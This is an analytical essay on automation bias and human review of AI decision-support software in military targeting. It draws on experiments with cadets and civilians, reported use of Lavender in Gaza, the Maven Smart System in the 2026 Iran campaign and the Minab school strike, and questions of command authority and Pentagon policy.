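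There is also some evidence that algorithms can read intentions better than people can. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* used *Golden Balls*, a game show in which two contestants talked and then secretly chose to cooperate or to betray each other. People who watched the conversations were not very good at predicting the choice, and algorithms did significantly better. The researchers then flagged some videos as likely cooperation or likely betrayal, and viewers relied significantly more on flags they saw before the video than on flags they saw afterwards. That extra reliance is useful when the algorithm is the better judge, but the contestants had not studied the algorithm in order to fool it, as a military adversary might.

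### Checking a machine's work

Officers who use decision-support software review its output for hours, and that seems to change how they treat it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 Americans check carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Participants who also had to correct wrong figures let more of them through than those who only had to say whether a figure was wrong. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, and attitude toward AI predicted performance better than age, sex or any other demographic trait.

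The critics' claim that refusing takes more work than accepting therefore has some experimental support. If officers can accept a label with one click but have to fill in a form to reject it, they will accept more wrong labels. A headquarters might also want some officers who are sceptical of the system on the night shift.

Human review can look like rubber-stamping in real institutions too. Prisons in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Officials confirm or change its rating after seeing it. According to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, though just 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Such frequent agreement may be reasonable if most inmates get a low rating and most of those ratings are right. But nobody shows the officials the 18% figure, so they have little reason to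 be more suspicious of a high rating than a low one.

A machine's reading can influence people before they open the evidence. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who could choose between a viewer with AI and one without. The patient list already showed which cases the AI had tagged "normal". Some radiologists read all of these in the AI viewer, which could show them in quick succession, and then switched to the other software for the rest, partly because this made later discussions with colleagues easier. This spoiled the planned comparison, and the researchers had to change their analysis. Hiding the AI's markings until the radiologist had studied the X-ray would not have prevented the problem, because the tags in the list had already affected how they read.

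Ranked target lists also put the machine's reading first. Officers might look at raw footage before seeing any labels, but still view it in the order the machine ranked it.

Evidence also supports Pfaff's paradox about reliable systems. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of automation bias studies found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which lay people did a simulated medical task. A warning about possible mistakes made them less likely to absorb the AI's bias, but the experiments found no sign that false alarms and misses affected their trust differently. Doctors, and presumably officers, have stronger reasons than lay people to care which kind of error they face.

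### Cadets and civilians

There is much less evidence about soldiers. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest relevant experiment in 2022 and published it in 2024, but their subjects were 9,000 ordinary adults in nine countries. Each had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge showed automation bias by trusting it too much, and those with the most were better calibrated. Short training courses may therefore move officers from slight aversion to excessive trust.

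In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Everyone learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. Participants then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, an adviser gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

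The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the civilians in 9.0%, including trials in which the advice was right. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences in background. In both cases, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

Military training is one possible reason for the difference between cadets and civilians, but there are others. The cadets took the test three years later, when AI was far more familiar. They were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%, where guessing would have earned about 50%. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that following advice that turns out to be wrong may have been the best choice given what the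 person knew, so counting such cases, in this or any other study in the field, does not by itself measure bad judgment. The difference between cadets and civilians remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, however, so skill is unlikely to explain all of it.

Both groups apparently rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but this figure is doubtful. If it were right, algorithm aversion would be a far bigger problem than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues say they looked at cases in which the AI's advice contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five of the easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in about four ninths of them, or about 520 trials. The cadet results cover 516. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the cadets in only about half of those trials. The "rejections" therefore probably include many cadets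 who were already right, received matching advice, and had nothing to change. If so, the 45% figure does not show how often people rejected good advice that they needed.

Cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1%) as for an AI (6.5%), which bears on the view that AI merely replaces the staff's reading. The description of the adviser had a larger effect. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when they read that testing was still going on. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible in general, but in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, so the description alone gave its mistakes more influence.

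Paul Lushenko has studied soldiers' attitudes rather than their judgments. He surveyed cadets with Robert Sparrow in 2024, and in 2025 he published an experiment in which members of the US military compared hypothetical uses of AI. In Kahn and colleagues' summary of the results, respondents trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about how armies should use and oversee it. An officer who favours strict oversight in a survey may still accept a label without checking it after seeing dozens that night. Beck's sceptics did catch more errors, but they were civilians checking spreadsheets.

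The cadets' result has a more basic limit as evidence about machine-first interpretation, because every cadet classified the aircraft before receiving any advice. This was human-first interpretation, and they did it fairly well. An officer who opens a map on which the aircraft is already marked red has no earlier answer to defend. The experiment also could not measure missed alerts, because the adviser always either gave an opinion or was out of reach.

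### The missing experiment

Like the cadet study, much research on human and machine judgment uses the judge-advisor system, in which a person answers, sees advice and then answers again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses it to study advice from several AIs, and *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses it to study what happens when an AI sometimes declines to advise. Researchers need the first answer to calculate the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves toward the advice. But asking for it means these studies don't test the situation that worries critics of machine framing, in which a person sees the machine's reading before forming a judgment.

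A better test would give serving officers ambiguous evidence and vary whether they saw the machine's reading first. The cases could come from exercises in which the officer playing the enemy had written down his intentions and sealed them in advance. One group would study unlabelled footage and reports, write down the explanations they thought possible, and then see the machine's reading. A second group would see the same material with the machine's labels, ranking and summary already added, as they would in a headquarters. A third group would work without the machine.

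A fourth group should see the same labels as the second but believe that a human analyst wrote them. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a similar arrangement for mammograms. Radiologists reviewed markings from either an AI or a colleague, and for half of the cases they did not know which. If officers anchored just as strongly on labels they thought came from an analyst, that would support the argument that commanders have never interpreted first, and the remedy would have to cover human briefers too.

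The machine would need to mislabel some objects, miss others, and identify others correctly but give the wrong reason for their being there. Most existing experiments never test that last kind of mistake. Some officers would have 45 seconds and others five minutes. The researchers would record which footage the officers opened, how many explanations they considered, and their final answers. A group that scored well but stopped looking at the evidence would be in the same position as the INSEAD teams, which did fine until the algorithm failed.

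Guo and colleagues offer a sensible way to score the results. Suppose officers alone are right in 70% of cases and the machine alone in 80%, and that someone who always knew which of them to trust could reach 90%. Combining the two could then add up to ten points to the machine's score. If the machine-first group scores 82% and the human-first group 85%, they have achieved 20% and 50% of the possible gain. The framework also distinguishes trusting the machine too often from trusting it on the wrong occasions. A general warning might correct the first fault but would do little for the second, so the two need different remedies.

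The experiment would need to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the radiologists' 62% and 66%, researchers would need about 2,250 judgments of wrong machine readings in each order. If each officer worked through 40 cases and the machine was wrong in eight, that would take about 280 officers per group, and somewhat more in practice because the same officer's judgments tend to be similar. Fogliato and colleagues had eight radiologists in one group and eleven in the other. Detecting an effect as large as the 29-point gap between people who had and had not seen a wrong verdict would take only about 45 judgments per group. Kahn and colleagues recruited 236 cadets from a single course by offering bonus points worth 0.1% of the grade, so the US Army should be able to recruit enough officers.

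## Whether commanders in combat have had time to question the machine's picture

An experimenter can give an officer 45 seconds or five minutes to review a machine's labels and see what changes. Nobody controls that time in a war, and armies rarely publish how long their reviewers had. The evidence from combat is mostly anonymous interviews, official statements and leaks from investigations. Nearly all of it concerns two campaigns, Israel's in Gaza and the American one against Iran in 2026.

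### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's two best-known targeting systems in Gaza were Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which scores people on how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Conversation classes both as decision support because people still make the final decision.

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in the Israeli-Palestinian *+972 Magazine*. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. They said that at its peak Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that the army approved its wide use after manually checking several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising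 a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

If the 90% accuracy rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. This is not a count of wrongful strikes, since marking people is different from attacking them. The reported check was light. At 20 seconds a name, one person could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five 40-hour weeks.

The check's narrow purpose matters more than its 20-second length. The officer was confirming that the target was male. According to Abraham's sources, the armed groups had no women fighters, so a woman's name meant that the machine had made a mistake. The check could not catch a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked. The sources mentioned police and rescue workers whose communications resembled those of militants, and people whose phone had once belonged to a militant. Spending 20 minutes on the same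 check would not have caught these errors.

One source also said that the number of names on the list kept changing with where the army set the bar for calling someone a Hamas operative. Later reporting has put more weight on this threshold, and on the confidence levels that commanders accepted, than on the speed of individual approvals. Suppose a stricter setting gives 20,000 names, of which 95% are right (both figures are invented), and the looser one gives 37,000, of which 90% are right. Overall accuracy falls by only five points, but only 14,300 of the 17,000 added names are right, so about one in six of the added people is not a militant. Whoever approves the looser setting accepts that error rate for all the added people at once, before any officer reviews a name.

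If this account is right, it slightly weakens the case made by critics of machine framing, because commanders kept control of the most important setting and used it to get more targets. Reviews were quick because commanders had decided that the machine's output was good enough.

The Israeli military rejected Abraham's account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful.

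The two sides agree that such a system existed and that analysts used it. They disagree about whether its output worked as a list of targets or as a source of leads, and about whether officers made the independent examination. Tired officers may skip an examination that the rules require, so the military's description of its rules does not refute the officers' description of their shifts. But the officers are anonymous, and outsiders can't tell how typical the 20 seconds were. Part of the dispute may also be about the word "AI". Human Rights Watch (2026), which has documented the digital tools Israel used in Gaza, notes that only some of them use AI. Whatever the software is called, an analyst who opens a database and finds a man already marked as a probable militant sees the machine's classification before making their own.

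### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Post, cited in The Conversation, reported that the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, struck about 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, partly because of AI. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that Maven had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets and had shortened targeting time.

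Central Command, which ran the campaign, has described the software's role only in general terms. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in a video on 11 March that AI tools "help us sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". He added, Newswav reported, that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Neither remark indicates how long those humans had to decide or how often they rejected a target.

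The software was reportedly the Maven Smart System (MSS) working with Anthropic's Claude. Klare writes that commanders could use them to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. After an attack, the software could use the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. The New York Times (2026) reported more cautiously that Claude does not directly create targets but works with MSS and other programs to identify points of interest.

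Reports have not always distinguished between the targets AI suggested and the targets struck. According to The Decoder, Claude inside MSS "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one", but American forces also struck about that many. If both figures were right and referred to the same targets, the reviewers would have accepted every suggestion. It seems more likely that someone misreported the number struck as the number suggested.

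A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds. It is tempting to read this as the time officers had to check each target, but it is only the average gap between them. Review time also depends on how many teams work in parallel and how many targets still need a review that day:

time per target = teams × time available / targets to review

The real numbers of teams and prepared targets are secret. Some invented ones show how far the answer can move:

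| Teams | Targets to review on the day | Time for each target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 1,000 | 29 minutes |
| 20 | 200, with the other 800 reviewed earlier | 2.4 hours |

The rate does not prove that the reviews were careful, either, because a thousand strikes in a day are possible with hours of scrutiny for each target or with almost none. The targeting expert who could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven could have signed off all 1,000 alone in twelve and a half hours.

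Many of the targets were already known. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that American planners have spent decades building files on fixed sites in Iran, such as bases and factories, and that military AI mostly helps to find moving or unknown targets. But according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, planners reportedly added hundreds of locations in the last few weeks before the war, to a database in which some of the intelligence was already several years old.

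Preparing targets in advance gives reviewers more time in total, but the evidence can go out of date in the meantime. If reviewers studied a site carefully for a week in 2012 but for only ten seconds in 2026, its average review time would be misleadingly long.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Other death tolls run as high as 175.

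The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. It was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International study of satellite images reported by Air Force Times. The school had its own website and posted on social media.

The US military had the means to know this. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting on the Pentagon's investigation, commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

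Part of the reason may be that Iran's navy received little scrutiny. The New York Times reported that it had never been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea. A person familiar with the preliminary finding said in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* that Central Command took its coordinates from the agency's outdated data.

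Reviewers had later chances to catch the mistake. Albergotti writes that they look over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software that compares old and new satellite images almost pixel by pixel. His sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab. Reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to ask.

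In July, CNN reported that, according to three people, officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", even though the Pentagon's target-development platform had such alerts built in. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the sources believed this contributed directly to the strike. CNN also reported that the Pentagon had delayed a standard intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

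The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Cooper testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. The public therefore knows about the findings only from what unnamed officials have told journalists, and some of those officials may want to protect their own part of the organisation.

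### What part AI played

As of March, AI seemed to have played little or no part in the strike on the school. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was probably not to blame and attributed the strike to human error. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the target list probably contained an intelligence error. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at the images would have revealed the school.

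By September the reports gave AI a larger role. Investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with faulty intelligence and outdated images. Some Central Command staff had expected MSS to flag outdated or inconsistent information, but it had not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

These findings are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest. Human analysts had recorded the site as military, the software passed their record on, and some staff trusted the software to flag any errors. Assuming a record is right because the software raised no warning is a form of automation bias. No report describes a detector mislabelling the school as a barracks. Erfan's headline, in which the Pentagon "blames AI", is therefore close to false, although the article also lists the outdated intelligence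 and the staff cuts.

Klare's account is the hardest to reconcile with the others. He writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school was "added to an AI-generated target list" without enough human supervision. Albergotti's former officials thought it had probably been on a list that people compiled over decades. Their version fits better with the 2019 note and the outdated database, but it is an inference from how the military usually works, and only the unreleased report could settle which account is right.

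It is also unclear how the July and September accounts fit together. In one, people ignored the software's warnings, while in the other they were waiting for a warning that never came. Both can be true if the alerts were in one program and the staff were watching another. The difference matters because adding more warnings would help people who were waiting for one, but would probably do nothing for people who ignored them.

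Minab offers some support for each of the main views. Analysts had interpreted the target years before the war, which fits the view that commanders have never been the first to interpret the battlefield. Supporters of decision support can argue, as Albergotti does, that better software might have saved the school. Critics can point to officers who stopped looking because they believed a machine was doing it for them.

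The case reflects poorly on human review as such. In the procedure Albergotti describes, people looked first, and the image-comparison software ran only if they noticed something wrong. But the reviewers already had a file that called the place a military facility, so this was not fully human-first interpretation. A colleague's label in an old database can anchor people much as a detector's label can.

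A shortage of time is also not clearly the cause. The military had seven years to connect the analyst's note to the database and, if it followed its usual practice, a day or two for the last check. If CNN's sources are right, somebody chose to skip a step to save time. The number of targets may have made that feel necessary, but a headquarters that wants to strike 1,000 places on the first day is responsible for that number too.

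### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026, three days before the findings about over-reliance came out, witnesses told a congressional hearing in Washington that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, hosted the hearing. Its hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists the witnesses as researchers and campaigners from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance.

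No one from the Pentagon, Central Command or Palantir was on that list. The hearing could therefore cover the concern about hurried approvals, but nobody there could say with authority how long the reviewers in Epic Fury had spent. The commission also added Abraham's article on Lavender to its record, which gives the article a wider audience but does not corroborate its figures.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the most important question is whether AI only supports the steps from finding a target to striking it, or controls them. Joseph Votel, another retired general, favours using AI to help select targets because it can go through far more data than people can. By Deptula's test, nothing went wrong at Minab, since people were in control from the first file to the launch. The test is reasonable for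 autonomous weapons, but it does little to show whether the people in control had an accurate picture.

### Three different failures

Discussions of these cases tend to treat three separate problems as one: the machine can misread good evidence, someone can give it a false record, and the human check can be too short or too narrow to catch either mistake.

| Failure | Reported in Gaza | Reported at Minab | What could catch it |
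|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong machine reading | Lavender marks a rescue worker because his communications resemble a militant's | None | Comparing the machine's answer with independent evidence |
| Wrong record | A phone still counts as a militant's after it has changed hands | The school is still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Comparing the record with something newer |
| Inadequate human check | About 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target is male | Officials pass over warnings to re-verify old intelligence | Enough time, and access to evidence outside the file |

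Misidentification, outdated records and lack of time are separate problems, and fixing one may leave the others. A perfect image detector would not have corrected the file on Minab unless someone had run it on a recent image. Newer records would not have stopped Lavender from misidentifying rescue workers as militants. An extra hour with the same outdated file might only have increased confidence in it.

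An accurate machine can also make a false record more dangerous. Officers who have seen it identify hundreds of vehicles correctly may also trust a label it copied from a database, and the two kinds of label can look the same on the screen. If the display showed each label's date and origin, a reviewer could at least see that "Revolutionary Guard facility" was an old human judgment rather than a new one by the machine.

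Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to MSS since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened its reviews of planned targets. But MSS still can't correct the official databases by itself, and some defence officials expect outdated intelligence to cause more deadly mistakes.

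These changes directly address false records. Whether they reduce mistakes overall depends on how reviewers respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 targets have a false record.

| | False records the software flags | False records people catch among the rest | Mistaken strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags, careful reviewers | 0 | 80 of 100 | 20 |
| Flags, equally careful reviewers | 50 | 40 of 50 | 10 |
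| Flags, reviewers who rely on them | 50 | 15 of 50 | 35 |

The flags halve mistakes if everybody stays alert and acts on them. If reviewers relax and catch only 30% of the unflagged errors instead of 80%, the headquarters ends up with more mistaken strikes than it had without the software. The break-even catch rate is 60%. Central Command's staff were apparently relying on MSS to catch old data before it had these features, so it would be surprising if they relied on it less now that it has them.

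A military could find out which row it is in only if it records what its software displayed and what its reviewers then did. The American record on this is not encouraging. In February 2024, US forces carried out dozens of strikes in Iraq and Syria with the acknowledged help of AI, and Newswav names Abdul-Rahman as the first known civilian killed in them. According to Tech Policy Press, when the Pentagon was asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq that year, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

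## What happens to authority and responsibility when others set the frame

An armed force that cannot tell whether AI played a part in a strike will also struggle to tell whose judgment the strike reflected. The name on the order shows only who gave it. Formal authority is the right to give the order, practical authority is having one's interpretation of the situation be the one people act on, and responsibility is having to answer for the result. In a small headquarters with paper maps, one officer often had all three. When software prepares the picture of the battlefield, they can more easily be divided.

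### A changed threshold

Suppose a colonel's brigade uses the hypothetical launcher detector from earlier, set to the looser threshold. The colonel's critical information requirements (CCIR) put launchers first, so the staff spend most of each night checking 288 alerts, about two-thirds of them false. When they complain, an engineer from the software's contractor tries to help by switching to the stricter threshold. Alerts fall to about 90, the staff finish by midnight, and the drones that used to check launcher alerts now look at armoured vehicles on a road to the south.

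The brigade now gives more attention to armour because of a number the engineer chose, although launchers are still at the top of the colonel's list. The map also shows 20 fewer real launchers. The colonel has the same authority to give orders as before and will still have to answer if one of the missing launchers destroys a bridge.

The colonel has lost some practical authority, but nobody has quite gained it. Saying that the engineer commands the brigade would overstate his role, since he may never have heard of the bridge and has no opinion on whether launchers matter more than tanks. If the engineer explains the trade-off and the colonel accepts it, the colonel regains that authority without any change to the software.

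Launcher alerts have fallen by more than two-thirds overnight. If nobody tells the staff about the new setting, an officer could reasonably conclude that the enemy has pulled back its rocket artillery.

Formal authority and responsibility can also move separately:

| Event | Who may give the order | Whose reading prevails | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer changes the threshold and tells nobody | The colonel, as before | Shifts towards the engineer's setting | The colonel, as before |
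| The colonel lets battalion commanders strike launchers without asking | Now the battalion commanders too | The same display, as before | The colonel, who cannot delegate responsibility |
| The army makes an intelligence officer answerable for missed launchers but gives her no access to the settings | The colonel, as before | The same display, as before | Now the intelligence officer too |

The last row is probably the most tempting for an institution after an accident, because it lets the institution hold a named person responsible without changing the software.

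The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June order on AI in national security, addresses part of the engineer problem. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that soldiers depend on without the federal government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether a new threshold counts as a material change. Even if it does, an office in Washington could approve the change without telling the colonel. The order usefully protects the government from its suppliers, but it does not guarantee a commander any say over the settings.

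Matei and Reed want the US Army to place more software engineers directly with units, as the XVIII Airborne Corps did. Engineers working alongside a unit can make more changes to its software than engineers in another country, but the commander can also ask them in person what they changed.

### Whether a shared picture pulls decisions upward

Mission command leaves practical authority with subordinates on the assumption that they usually read the local situation best. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, says it arose because nineteenth-century armies had become too fast and too spread out for anyone to control from the centre. If delegation was partly a response to what commanders could not see, a display that lets a general see every platoon removes part of the case for it. The article warns that an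 "omniscient operational picture" may tempt senior officers to manage every tactical action themselves. It also quotes a French Army observation that centralising digital tools can "slow down, paralyse, or discourage subordinate initiative".

Such warnings are old. The same article cites a 1996 prediction that mission command would die with the last non-digital company command. Thirty years later, mission command is still American doctrine, though that doesn't prove that commanders practice it.

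A battalion commander will notice when a general telephones about a single tank, but a decision that arrives as information is harder to notice. Matei and Reed imagine a battalion commander who, instead of 40 separate updates about collapsed bridges, receives one message saying that the primary supply route is compromised and recommending an alternative via "objective blue" within four hours. They offer this as an example of clarity, and the message is clear. But suppose the commander's order says only to reach the river by dawn, leaving the route to him. The software has now more or less chosen it for him. One of the 40 updates might have described a damaged bridge that could still carry his light vehicles, though not heavy lorries. Nobody has forbidden him to use that bridge, but he doesn't know about it.

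Matei and Reed think condensed information gives subordinates more room to act. In their scheme, abundant detail flows up from the field, and short statements of intent flow back down with only the information each unit needs, so the system still works over a poor radio link. Their best point is that overload itself centralises command. An officer may wait for headquarters to make sense of 40 unsorted reports, but can act on one clear sentence and a purpose. They accept that seeing so much detail can tempt leaders to "hover over every tactical decision", and they want careful design to prevent it.

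Neither side has much evidence. The exercise figure that Matei and Reed report comes from a simulation by systems-engineering students at West Point, in which AI aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing at it from 11.0 minutes to 7.7, a 30% reduction. That figure cannot distinguish between junior officers deciding faster and a general deciding for them. The Defence Horizon article is conceptual and has no exercise data.

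The measures that Matei and Reed propose for future trials would not settle the question either. They would track data volume, processing speed, the length of the whole cycle, and users' trust in the output. The trust measure would depend partly on how often users adopt the system's recommendations, so a brigade that accepted every recommendation would score well on it. None of the measures would count the occasions when a subordinate departs from the expected plan for a good reason, and mission command exists largely for those occasions.

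Ukraine's experience suggests that the purpose behind the software matters. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that Ukraine's Delta software grew from the needs of front-line units, not from a wish to let a commander micromanage the whole force. This is evidence about how Delta was designed, but weaker evidence about who makes which decisions now that headquarters at every level can open the same map.

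Both mechanisms could easily operate in the same battalion. Its commander may get shorter orders and fewer calls, and so more formal freedom, while depending more heavily on a picture someone else has condensed. Annett's movable authority, which shifts human approval as tempo and risk change, would help only where the people it empowers can also change the framing. An exercise could test this dependence simply by cutting the feed halfway through and seeing which battalions carry on.

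### Allies on one platform

Coalitions deliberately divide formal authority. Each government keeps some right to refuse tasks for its own troops, through restrictions called national caveats. A German battery and a Polish one stationed side by side might have different rules about what they may shoot at. CSET's *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 report by Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn, describes staffs tracking these caveats in "enormous spreadsheets". It argues that AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) could track them better, build a common picture, speed up decisions about what to disclose, and translate.

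These are real benefits. According to the report, language barriers have contributed to near-fatal incidents in the field. It describes political will and bureaucracy as the main obstacles, although NATO has moved quickly by its own standards. Its version of the Maven Smart System (MSS) received full security approval in a year, whereas accreditation on American networks can take 18 months.

A caveat lets a government refuse to strike a target, but by then the shared platform has already described the target. The allies still share formal authority, but practical authority shifts toward whoever configures the platform. If the software misidentifies a truck as a launcher, every ally may be free to refuse the strike, but they will all be deciding whether to strike a launcher.

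The threshold problem gets worse when allies contribute detections from different software. Suppose two allies watch similar sectors, each with 100 launchers among 10,000 objects, but one uses the looser setting and the other the stricter one.

| Source of the "launcher" symbol | True alerts | All alerts | Chance that the symbol is a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally with the looser threshold | 90 | 288 | 31% |
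| Ally with the stricter threshold | 70 | about 90 | 78% |
| The shared map as a whole | 160 | about 378 | 42% |

If both symbols look the same, an officer who has learned from experience that about four in ten launchers on the map are real will trust one ally too much and the other too little. A NATO official quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) said in May that when allies share AI-processed data, they have to ask whose model produced it, on what training data, and "with what confidence threshold". He wants common standards for documenting models. These would fix the problem in the table above, since the map could then show which setting produced each symbol.

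Agreeing on a single model and threshold would also fix it, but then every ally would share the model's blind spots. The CSET report finds that some allies are publicly seeking "sovereign AI" instead, partly because they doubt the reliability of American suppliers and of American support. They have some reason for concern, since the June memorandum gives the US government, not its allies, a veto over changes to the software. According to the report, sovereign systems could complicate future operations, and they probably would. But they would also give a coalition a second interpretation from a different source, which it loses when every member uses the same platform.

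### A directive about weapons

The Pentagon's best-known rules on AI and force are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. A weapon needs a new review if later changes to its algorithms take it outside what those officials approved.

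These rules don't cover AI decision support because the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Yet MSS does much the same work as some software in semi-autonomous weapons, which the directive does cover. An operator chooses the target for these weapons, but the directive says their software may identify potential targets, cue them to operators and prioritize selected ones. The directive therefore applies to a detector inside a missile launcher but, on the usual reading, not to the same detector on a headquarters computer that sends orders to the launcher. A lawyer might still argue that the computer has become part of the weapon.

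The exclusion makes more sense given the directive's main aim, which is to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target. A weapon might stray and attack a bus, for example. A false picture usually leads to a different mistake, in which the missile hits the building the operators chose but they are wrong about what it is. The definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage, so lawyers could argue about particular cases, but the rules are plainly aimed at weapons that stray from their intended targets.

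Declaring MSS a semi-autonomous weapon would change less than one might expect, because such weapons are exempt from the senior review. But they do need realistic testing "against adaptive adversaries", data sources that people can audit, and operators trained in the system's limitations. The testing rule alone would be a considerable improvement, because the published accounts of the Air Force trials include no mention of an enemy trying to fool the software.

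The directive may be about to change. The June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published the update. There is also no agreement on what it should cover. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

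Bondar and Mande of CSIS would extend the term to software that directs weapons and can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This is sensible, but it would still leave out MSS as long as an officer approves each strike, even at 80 an hour. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would cover decision support explicitly. They want a named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. They also want readable records of the system's reasoning and a mandatory legal review. Naming a person would make it harder for everyone to blame someone else. But unless that person can also see and challenge the settings, they would be in the same position as the intelligence officer.

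The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, and would set up a repository for failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Such records could show whether somebody had changed a threshold the week before a strike. In June, the provisions were still in a committee draft, and the testing office that would have to check the systems faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

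More rules may not be enough. The Pentagon already has guidelines for responsible AI, but a congressional watchdog found in October that Pentagon projects do not always follow them closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The watchdog's survey included projects on target recognition, in which a machine makes the first identification of an object.

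### The duty to verify

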